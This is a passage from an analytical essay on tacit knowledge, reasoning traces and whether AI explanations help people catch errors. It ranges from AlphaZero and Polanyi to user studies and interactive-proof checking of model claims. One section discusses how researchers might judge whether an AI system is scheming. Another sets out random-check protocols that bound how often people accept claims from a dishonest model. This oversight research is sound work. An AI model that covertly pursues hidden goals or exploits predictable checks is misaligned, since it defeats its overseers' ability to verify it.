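They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the published counts imply one of at least 0.32, so the evidence against a chance result is weaker than the reported error implies.

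No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players this experienced. A position also counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. In the last phase, players often mentioned that move but chose another, which counted as a failure. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, and the grandmasters may have learned somewhat more or less about chess than the scores suggest.

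If the gain is real, the grandmasters used examples to learn something that nobody had stated. Schut and colleagues describe the idea behind the queen's retreat roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. Still, some of what AlphaZero learned can be put into words. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many familiar human concepts can be read from its network, although it was never trained on human games.

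### Polanyi and Sibley

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example is that we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. He argued that we rely on the features while attending to the face as a whole. If we attend to the features instead, we can stop seeing the whole, as a pianist may stumble when she thinks about her fingers. Witnesses can help the police assemble a face from pictures of noses and chins, but they cannot say how they match each picture to what they remember, so a list of features leaves out the skill needed to use it.

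Polanyi's earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), uses the example of a cyclist who starts to fall and steers into a curve. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and Polanyi is right that knowing it does not teach anyone to ride. But an engineer could use the rule to check a cyclist's path from a video. So even if an expert cannot state a rule, there may still be one. AlphaZero is an extreme case because its network is completely written down as numbers, but nobody can read those numbers as reasons.

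The philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no list of ordinary features is enough to establish that something is graceful or delicate. A painting may be delicate because of its pale colours and thin lines, but another painting with pale colours and thin lines may be insipid. Ordinary features can only rule such descriptions out. For example, a picture made up entirely of pale pastels can't be garish. By contrast, a shape is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but enough of the right evidence, such as learning quickly and solving hard problems, can settle that someone is intelligent.

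Sibley accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary ones. One could object that a full description of every mark on a canvas must then settle whether the painting is delicate, because an exact copy would be delicate too. But such a description applies only to that painting and its copies, so it provides no rule for judging the next one. Sibley also allowed that someone with no eye for grace could collect rules of thumb and often say the right thing, though a small change in the object could make them wrong.

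If Sibley is right, a model that calls a poem delicate "because of its short lines and soft consonants" may be right about the lines and consonants without having established that the poem is delicate. The reasons are still useful because they help the reader know what to notice. A critic who points out the consonants wants the reader to go back to the poem and hear them, and the reader can then judge for herself.

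### When giving reasons makes the judgement worse

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from 1st to 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who had not written down reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people choose reasons that are easy to put into words, then change their ratings to fit.

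A student may enjoy a jam that the experts ranked low. A 1993 study by Wilson and others avoids this problem by asking students how satisfied they were with their own choice. Those who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks from studies in which thinking in words had made people do worse, and tested whether step-by-step reasoning would do the same to models. These are GPT-4o's results:

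| Task | Answering directly | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Match a face to another picture of the same person | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot a logical inconsistency (one of three question sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Choose the best of four apartments (clearest differences) | 80% | 87% |
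| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |

Most of the models tested did worse with reasoning on the first three tasks. On the strings of letters, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on problems where GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse on that task, but it lost three points on the faces and needed 6.4 rounds instead of 2.3 for the vehicles.

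Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results on the other tasks to differences between people and models. A person comparing four apartments from a long list of facts cannot remember every fact, whereas a model can reread the list and add up the features.

The vehicle task shows most clearly what went wrong. One feature predicted the right label for eight of the ten vehicles, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it stayed at about eight correct answers. It probably kept relying on that feature in its written reasoning, although matching licence plates was a better method and easy to state. When the prompt told it to match plates, it did as well with reasoning as without.

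The strings of letters also had exact rules, since the researchers generated them from small diagrams that specify which letter may follow which. A person with the diagram could check any string letter by letter. These results therefore show that producing reasons can make an answer worse, but not that no reasons for the answer could be stated. The faces come closest to Polanyi's claim.

Models from 2024 are now old, and later evidence comes mostly from other tasks. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) studied problems in which a model has to work out a pattern from examples. It found that models were poor at stating the pattern and that their correct answers came mainly from inference they did not write out. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual letters, such as spotting a palindrome. Given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 without reasoning and 0.886 with it, while Gemma4-31B did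 about equally well either way.

Reasoning also has mixed effects on questions about people and everyday situations. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped models recognise what a speaker meant but hurt them on some trick questions about physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning improved the results, which suggests that the reasoning itself caused some of the failures.

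Intuitions are not always worth preserving, either. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the result for strings of letters. If reasoning weakens the influence of a model's learned associations, it may make the model worse at recognising patterns but also less prejudiced.

Asking for reasons can therefore change the answer they were meant to explain. A user can check for this by asking the same question in two new conversations, requesting only the answer in one and reasons before the answer in the other. If the answers differ consistently, the one with reasons isn't necessarily better.

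### Splitting a research question that has no clear test

Researchers face the same difficulty when they judge evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to decide whether a new AI system is scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In others, human judgement is systematically flawed, and the paper argues that weighing evidence about scheming is one of these.

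Suppose a team splits the question into parts. Some parts have clear answers, such as whether the code ran correctly and how often the system gave a false report. But another part may be how relevant an experiment is when it was done on a different model, one that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts can still disagree about that even if they agree on every number in the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that proposals for supervising AI by splitting up tasks usually assume that one person can judge each part correctly.

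They still think splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they do not say how often research questions meet this condition. Even then, splitting may not improve the verdict, because errors on the parts add up, as they do over the steps of a long argument.

Splitting a judgement into parts can also show where two experts disagree. Once they find that they differ only about whether one experiment is relevant, they can look for another experiment that would settle it. They could not do that while one said "safe" and the other said "unsafe".

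Putting the parts back together also takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a system is not scheming. Because all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would be.

### Formulas that beat experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a strong reason to doubt that expert judgements are as hard to break into parts as they feel. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, for example about who would succeed in training or reoffend. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

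Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by showing that the rule need not even have carefully chosen weights. One of his examples concerns graduate students at the University of Oregon. The formula gave three facts equal weight:

> score = test result + earlier grades + quality of earlier college

Each item is measured in standard deviations above or below the average, so no item counts more because of its units. The formula's scores correlated at 0.48 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, while the admissions committee's judgements correlated at 0.19. The comparison includes only students the committee had admitted, which makes the committee look worse than it was, because its judgements of them varied less than its judgements of all applicants.

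A formula treats the same facts the same way every time, whereas people vary from day to day and are swayed by striking but irrelevant details. Anyone can also check the formula's arithmetic and argue about its three items.

Experts may still be needed to supply the facts. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded particular features and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did. Recognising a feature under a microscope may well be a skill of the kind Polanyi had in mind, but combining the features was a separate task, which the formula did better than the doctors.

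Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A rule may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction. The usual point values in chess are also a simple formula. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice loses three points by that count, but it is good because of a pawn on h6 that the count leaves out. Simple formulas work well when a few facts carry most of the information and their effects roughly add up, but badly when the value of one fact depends on many others.

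Finding out whether an expert's judgement can be split into parts requires comparing the expert's results with those of a simple formula on the same cases. The expert's feeling that it cannot be split doesn't settle the question.

### Testing a judgement by its results

AlphaZero's estimate of a position can be wrong in a way that anyone with a strong chess program can detect. If v is 0.4, and White wins 50 of 100 games from that position, draws 40 and loses 10, the average result is:

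> (50 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.4

The estimate has passed a test that did not depend on AlphaZero's reasons. It is better to use a different program for the games, because AlphaZero could miss the same reply in both its estimate and the games.

Judgements by experts and language models can be tested in the same way if someone records them before the results are known. The record has to be long enough to give a useful estimate of accuracy. If a judge is right in 8 of 10 cases, her long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If she is right in 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The judgements also have to be more accurate than a simple rule. If 95% of tenants pay their rent on time, a model that predicts that every tenant will do so is right 95% of the time, but it doesn't help the landlord identify who will pay late.

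A good record supports a new judgement only if the new case resembles the old ones. A model's record from last year may not apply to its successor, and a record on short, common questions is weak evidence of how well a model answers rare ones. If a bank sees repayment results only for the people it lends to, it cannot tell from those results how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

Some judgements can't be tested by waiting for results, because the results would come too late or do too much harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that judgement improves in fields where people discover their errors, but that releasing a powerful AI system to find out whether it is scheming would be unsafe. As a partial substitute, they suggest giving models research problems that people solved after the models' training data ends. Researchers would know the answers but the models would not, so the researchers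 could measure how good the models' judgement is on similar questions.

Nothing that happens later will show whether a painting was correctly called "delicate". But several critics could sort unfamiliar paintings independently, and a researcher could test whether a model agrees with them as often as they agree with one another. A model that passed would be a good guide to what those critics call delicate, though someone who thinks the critics are wrong would still have to look at the paintings.

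## Readers: whether step-by-step explanations help people find errors

Readers can check a written solution to a school mathematics problem line by line, unlike a judgment of a painting. If step-by-step explanations help readers find errors anywhere, they should help with these problems. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the layout of the steps matters.

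### Four layouts for the same solution

One of their problems concerns a bathroom floor with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The sides are 5 feet and 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a solution gets 60 × 120 = 7,200 square inches, then divides by 12 instead of 144 and gives 600 square feet. (This error is invented.) The four formats would show it like this:

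- The plain chain of thought is ordinary text with one step after another.
- The interactive chain of thought shows one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. The problem and a summary of its facts stay visible beside the steps, and each quantity has its own colour.
- The program-like version turns each step into a line such as "area = 7200 / 12" and lists the current value of every quantity.
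- The graph puts each quantity in a box and draws arrows for the operations, so the reader can see that 7,200 leads to 600.

The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and randomly assigned each student one format. Every student judged ten solutions. One was correct, and each of the others had a different kind of planted error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students who called a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step. The researchers excluded four students who were extremely fast or slow, which left 125.

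| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive chain of thought | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format beat plain text on both accuracy measures by more than chance would explain. The differences in time could be due to chance, as could the differences in verdicts among the three interactive formats.

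The paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, faulty steps and times. Three different sets of data would almost never give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The main finding is based on the separate comparisons with plain text, which have their own values.

The interactive formats also share several features, so the experiment can't show which features helped. Undergraduates can solve these problems without help, but people who ask a model about tax law often can't work out the answer themselves.

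### Better checking or more suspicion

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, higher than the best group's average. A format could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious. The two readers in this table are invented.

| Reader | Errors caught | Correct solutions rejected | Score if 9 in 10 are wrong | Score if half are wrong |
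|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | 93% | 74% |

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, separates a reader's ability to tell good work from bad (d′) from her readiness to reject (c):

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of errors a reader catches, F is the share of correct solutions she rejects, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 16% into about −1, 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Both readers have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling wrong solutions from correct ones. The suspicious reader has a c of −1 instead of 0, so she needs less evidence to reject a solution.

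Each student saw only one correct solution, because Zhou and colleagues wanted to cover all nine kinds of error without tiring the students. One is too few to estimate F well. The results for faulty steps are better evidence, because a student who was merely suspicious would still have to pick the right step out of four to seven. The layout therefore probably helped students find errors. But all four groups had an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether having one is better than having none.

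### When the explanation defends a wrong answer

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, included a group that saw no explanations. They had 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection written to fool readers. Each group saw different material. GPT-3.5's own verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

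| What readers saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Overall, readers of the explanations were right 74% of the time and readers of the passages 73%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. Readers spent one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, readers of its explanations were right less often than those who saw only the claim. A reader who accepted every GPT-3.5 verdict would have been right 78% of the time.

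Showing readers arguments for both sides prevented the drop, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points when GPT-3.5 was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument in favour gave the same rank, with Wikipedia as the source, while the argument against gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader who saw only the two arguments could not tell which figure was invented.

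A current model would be wrong less often than GPT-3.5, though its mistakes might also be harder to notice.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

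| Theta's reply | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was already high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer had no sources, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation.

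Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions helped, although other differences between the questions may have contributed, since only three questions had contradictory explanations. In the experiment by Si and colleagues,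 a contradiction was also the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation.

Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". Of these experiments, this is the closest to what users do when they ask a model for its reasoning. People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample is too small to measure the effect of such prompts, but the results suggest that they can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

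One of those questions was about doubling the grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked a source.

### Missing steps and confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave 800 people one example each, consisting of a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether something was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in the reasoning in some examples and left it intact in others. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

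| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict right | Reported an error, verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |

A verdict counted as "right" if it matched the label in the test set, but other people could reasonably dispute that label. Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. Hidden premises were also the hardest for the models that judged whole proofs in the *Theoria* experiment. Some participants may have noticed that a step was missing but thought it too obvious for the omission to count as an error.

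In the table, people reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even when the reasoning had no planted error. Removing a step raised the share who reported an error by 27 percentage points when the verdict was right and by 21 when it was wrong. People seem to have distinguished flawed from sound reasoning about equally well in both cases, but to have reported errors more readily when they disliked the verdict. Park and colleagues instead interpret the link between agreement and missed errors as a lack of scrutiny.

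Confident words such as "definitely" reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording. These averages are so low that they must include the reasoning without planted errors, so some of the reduction may be fewer false alarms. Because every group saw an explanation, the experiment also can't show that the explanations made people more willing to accept wrong verdicts.

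### Reasoning written for the user

If readers struggle with a model's ordinary reasoning, the model could write its reasoning to suit them. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Llama 3.3 70B write self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it uses and a partial result. Readers could click a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could write a correction at that step, and the model would redo everything after it.

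The analysis covers 80 people, 37 of whom saw the new format and 43 an ordinary chain of thought. Each person judged solutions to four school mathematics problems, two of which the model had got wrong on its own.

| Result | New format | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
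| Wrong answers that feedback corrected | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format easier and more useful, but they did not judge answers any better with it. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The last row covers only people who had recognised at least one wrong answer, 13 (35%) of those with the new format and 24 (56%) of those with the ordinary one. These figures give no reason to think the new format helped people notice mistakes.

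Neither group did much better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting all four answers. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study scored higher, but they had to find planted errors and would have scored 90% by rejecting everything, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

The formats also differ, which may explain the results. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps, whereas Schröppel's model wrote about three times as much text. The model also wrote separate solutions for the two groups, so the errors in one group's solutions may have been harder to find.

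### Models as reviewers

Companies increasingly have one model review another's work. Park and colleagues tested six models on their examples, and the models found between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. The prompt made a large difference. In one comparison, detection of missing steps rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that described the kinds of error. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning. A prompt that focused on missing steps raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

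*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model reviewers are more willing to approve work when they see a record of it. The study used only 19 items and five models, and no human reviewers. In each item, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence for these always included a customer review that revealed the problem.

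Reviewers saw some recommendations alone and others with a record of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. The longest record included a false statement that the assistant had verified the requirement that a bad recommendation failed to meet. Reviewers still caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whichever record they saw.

However, the share of good recommendations they rejected also rose, from 39% without a record to 60% with the longest one. For Qwen3-next-80B, it rose from 58% to 96%. For two Claude Opus models, it rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. In signal detection terms, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones hardly changed, but the readiness to reject rose.

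In about 60% of these mistaken rejections, the reviewer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. That reason disappeared when the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name. Qwen's false alarms with the longest record then fell to 65%, but three of the five models still rejected more good recommendations when given more detailed records.

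Explanations had the opposite effect on the people who used Theta. But Chen and colleagues told the models to act as independent reviewers and gave them the evidence, so the difference may come from the task. The errors were also easy to confirm, and a persuasive record might still hide harder ones.

### Does an explanation have to make checking easier?

According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the answer instead of accepting reasoning that merely sounds plausible. The argument is appealing because a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and readers who can't test the explanation have little basis for telling the two apart.

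Taken literally, "only" is too strong. Most people who used Theta had no way to verify its explanations, yet the explanations raised correct decisions by 11.0 points when Theta was right and lowered them by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If Theta is right a share q of the time, the average gain in points is:

> 11.0 × q − 4.6 × (1 − q)

This is positive whenever Theta is right more than about 30% of the time. But people made most of this gain by agreeing more often, which improves results when the system is usually right, even if nobody checks anything. Accepting all of GPT-3.5's verdicts would score 78%, so someone who wanted only that benefit could skip the explanation.

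The claim is more accurate about what helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. When Theta gave sources, its users had something to check, and they agreed with its wrong answers less often. The interactive formats made the steps easier to follow, and students found more of the faulty ones. When a step was missing, readers had nothing on the page to test, and most didn't notice the omission.

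Schröppel's results are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. His format was meant to make checking easier, and people rated it as easier to use, but their judgements did not improve. If we take this to mean that the format did not make checking easier, then no result could count against the account. A fair test needs a separate measure of how easy an answer is to verify, such as how long readers take to find a known error.

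An explanation that is easy to check may also fail because readers don't check it. People accepted about seven in ten of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. The explanation about Brazil gave both populations, so a reader could divide 213 by 430 in a few seconds and see that the result contradicts the answer. She would still need a source for the two populations before concluding that Brazil's share is about half.

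## Checking a conference schedule without trusting the explanation

The readers in these experiments decided for themselves what to check and when to stop. A reader who settles both in advance can sometimes put a limit on her chance of accepting a wrong answer, even if the model that wrote the explanation is unreliable or dishonest. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is possible.

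In computer science, an interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions whose answers it can check, so it doesn't have to trust the prover. Zhang and colleagues treat a language model as the prover and a person with limited time as the verifier. The classical theory assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes, but in their version the person can misread a record and the model can give a useless answer to a fair question.

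### The schedule

In the main example, a model writes a conference schedule and claims that it is free of conflicts. For the claim to be true, the records must show that speakers and rooms are available whenever a session needs them, and no speaker or room can have two sessions at the same time. Suppose the schedule lists Lee for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer asks whether Lee can attend both, the model has to point to the two entries, and their times overlap regardless of what else it writes.

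One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. Accepting it takes longer:

1. Before the conversation starts, the organizer writes a complete list of the requirements that the schedule must meet.
2. She picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records.
3. She compares the reply with the original records. If the requirement does not hold or the reply does not match, she rejects the schedule.
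4. If the check passes, she adds to a running total of evidence and picks again at random. She accepts the schedule when the total reaches a threshold that she set in advance.
5. If she runs out of time first, she rejects the schedule. This means only that she did not find enough evidence to accept it.

Because the choice is random, the model can't influence what she checks next. If her next check depended on the model's answers, they could lead her to check only requirements the schedule meets and miss the one it violates.

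She can also ask clarifying questions, such as why a session is in a small room. The answers may suggest something to check, but they aren't evidence that the schedule has no conflicts, because a model could give equally good answers about a schedule that has one. Asking also takes some of her limited time.

### Fifty-nine random checks

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. A random check finds the problem with probability 1/20, so it misses it 95% of the time. If she picks from the full list each time, the chance that n checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ:

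> 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

She therefore needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Checking each of the 20 requirements once takes about a third of the work and is certain to find the problem if she makes no mistakes. Sampling without repeats saves almost no work compared with checking all 20, since after 19 different requirements there is still a 5% chance that the problem is in the last one.

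Zhang and colleagues track the evidence with a number that starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by the highest probability with which a false claim could pass. Here that probability is 0.95, so each pass raises the number by about 5%. A failed check sets it to 0. If the organizer wants to accept a false schedule at most 5% of the time, her threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which the number reaches on the 59th pass.

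The threshold works because the number cannot grow on average when the schedule is false. Each check multiplies it by 1 ÷ 0.95 at most 95% of the time and by 0 otherwise:

> 0.95 × (1 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × 0 = 1

Over many false schedules, the average therefore never rises above 1, so at most one in 20 of them can reach 20. A larger share would push the average above 1.

Reaching 20 doesn't mean the schedule is 95% likely to be correct, because that also depends on how often the model writes correct schedules. If the model never does, every schedule she accepts is wrong.

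### Two guarantees and what they require

To allow for human mistakes, Zhang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a check that the person gets wrong always passes. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most:

> 1 − c × (1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. If the organizer does it correctly 99% of the time, the formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.9505, and she needs 60 passes instead of 59.

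They prove two guarantees:

- If the claim is false, the person accepts it with probability at most the chosen limit (5% here), however the model adapts its answers.
- If the claim is true, the person accepts it with probability at least a × c multiplied over all the rounds, where a is the lowest chance that the model answers adequately. There must also be enough time to reach the threshold.

The second guarantee weakens quickly. Even if the model always answers adequately, 60 checks that are each 99% reliable have only about a 55% chance of all being right (0.99⁶⁰), so the organizer might reject nearly half of all correct schedules. If she checked all 20 requirements once with the same reliability, she would accept a correct schedule at least 82% of the time and miss a single conflict at most 1% of the time. Small errors add up in a long review, as they do in a long argument, so either can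 fail even when the claim is true.

Anyone who applies the method must supply q, c and a, along with a claim that is definitely true or false and records that stay fixed during the review. For the schedule, the complete list provides q. The value of c is harder to justify because it has to hold for every answer the model could give, including an accurate answer laid out in a confusing way. It would not be enough for people to be right 99% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues do not offer a way to get these numbers from ordinary conversation.

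Their calculations show that the method requires many checks. A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements: one availability check for each session, plus a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs. With a 5% limit and an organizer who is right 90% of the time, 332 checks have to pass. If she makes a random check in only one round in five and follows her suspicions in the rest, the number rises to 1,663. Her suspicions may well lead her to a conflict, but nobody can say in advance how often, so a pass on those rounds adds no guaranteed evidence.

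### Why five checks are enough for a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices in the usual way takes 8,000 multiplications, but Freivalds' test can check a claimed product without repeating them all. Suppose a model claims that A × B = C, where each matrix is written row by row:

> A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry should be 50. The test picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares this with C × t. With two columns there are four possible choices:

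| t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so the check catches it whenever the second number in t is 1. For matrices of any size, a wrong product fails the check at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Five checks therefore leave at most a (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 chance of missing the error, or about 3%. Each pass doubles the evidence total, which goes from 16 to 32 on the fifth.

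The number of checks depends on what share of the possible checks a false answer would fail:

| Share failed by a false answer | Checks needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |

A few random checks are enough only when a false answer would fail many of the possible checks. A schedule that puts Lee in two sessions at once can meet every other requirement, so a few random checks would probably miss the conflict. Recalculating random entries of a large matrix would probably miss a single wrong entry for the same reason. Freivalds' test avoids this problem by adding up many entries in each check, so one error affects half of the possible checks. Few of the questions people ask a model have a test like this, and checking a few random steps of a long argument would probably miss a single flaw.

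Zhang and colleagues also use the matrix product to compare a person who makes five of these checks with one who multiplies the matrices directly. They limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 5% and the chance of rejecting a correct one to 10%. The five checks guarantee error rates of at most 3.3% and 8.9%, within both limits. Direct multiplication guarantees at most 6.2% for each, which is above the first limit. These figures depend on how hard each task is assumed to be for a person. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it met both limits too. The example shows that smaller checks can be better, but not that they are better for real people.

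### Simulations with a model as the verifier

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) reports simulations, with no human participants, in which one language model acts as a prover and another as a verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier can accept, reject or challenge the weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns. The researchers then compare two groups of answers: those that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed, and all the others.

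They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The HLE percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct when accepted unchanged | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% of 108 | 51.1% of 90 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% of 85 | 62.8% of 113 |
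| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% of 112 | 90.7% of 86 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% of 158 | 22.3% of 355 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% of 268 | 31.0% of 245 |

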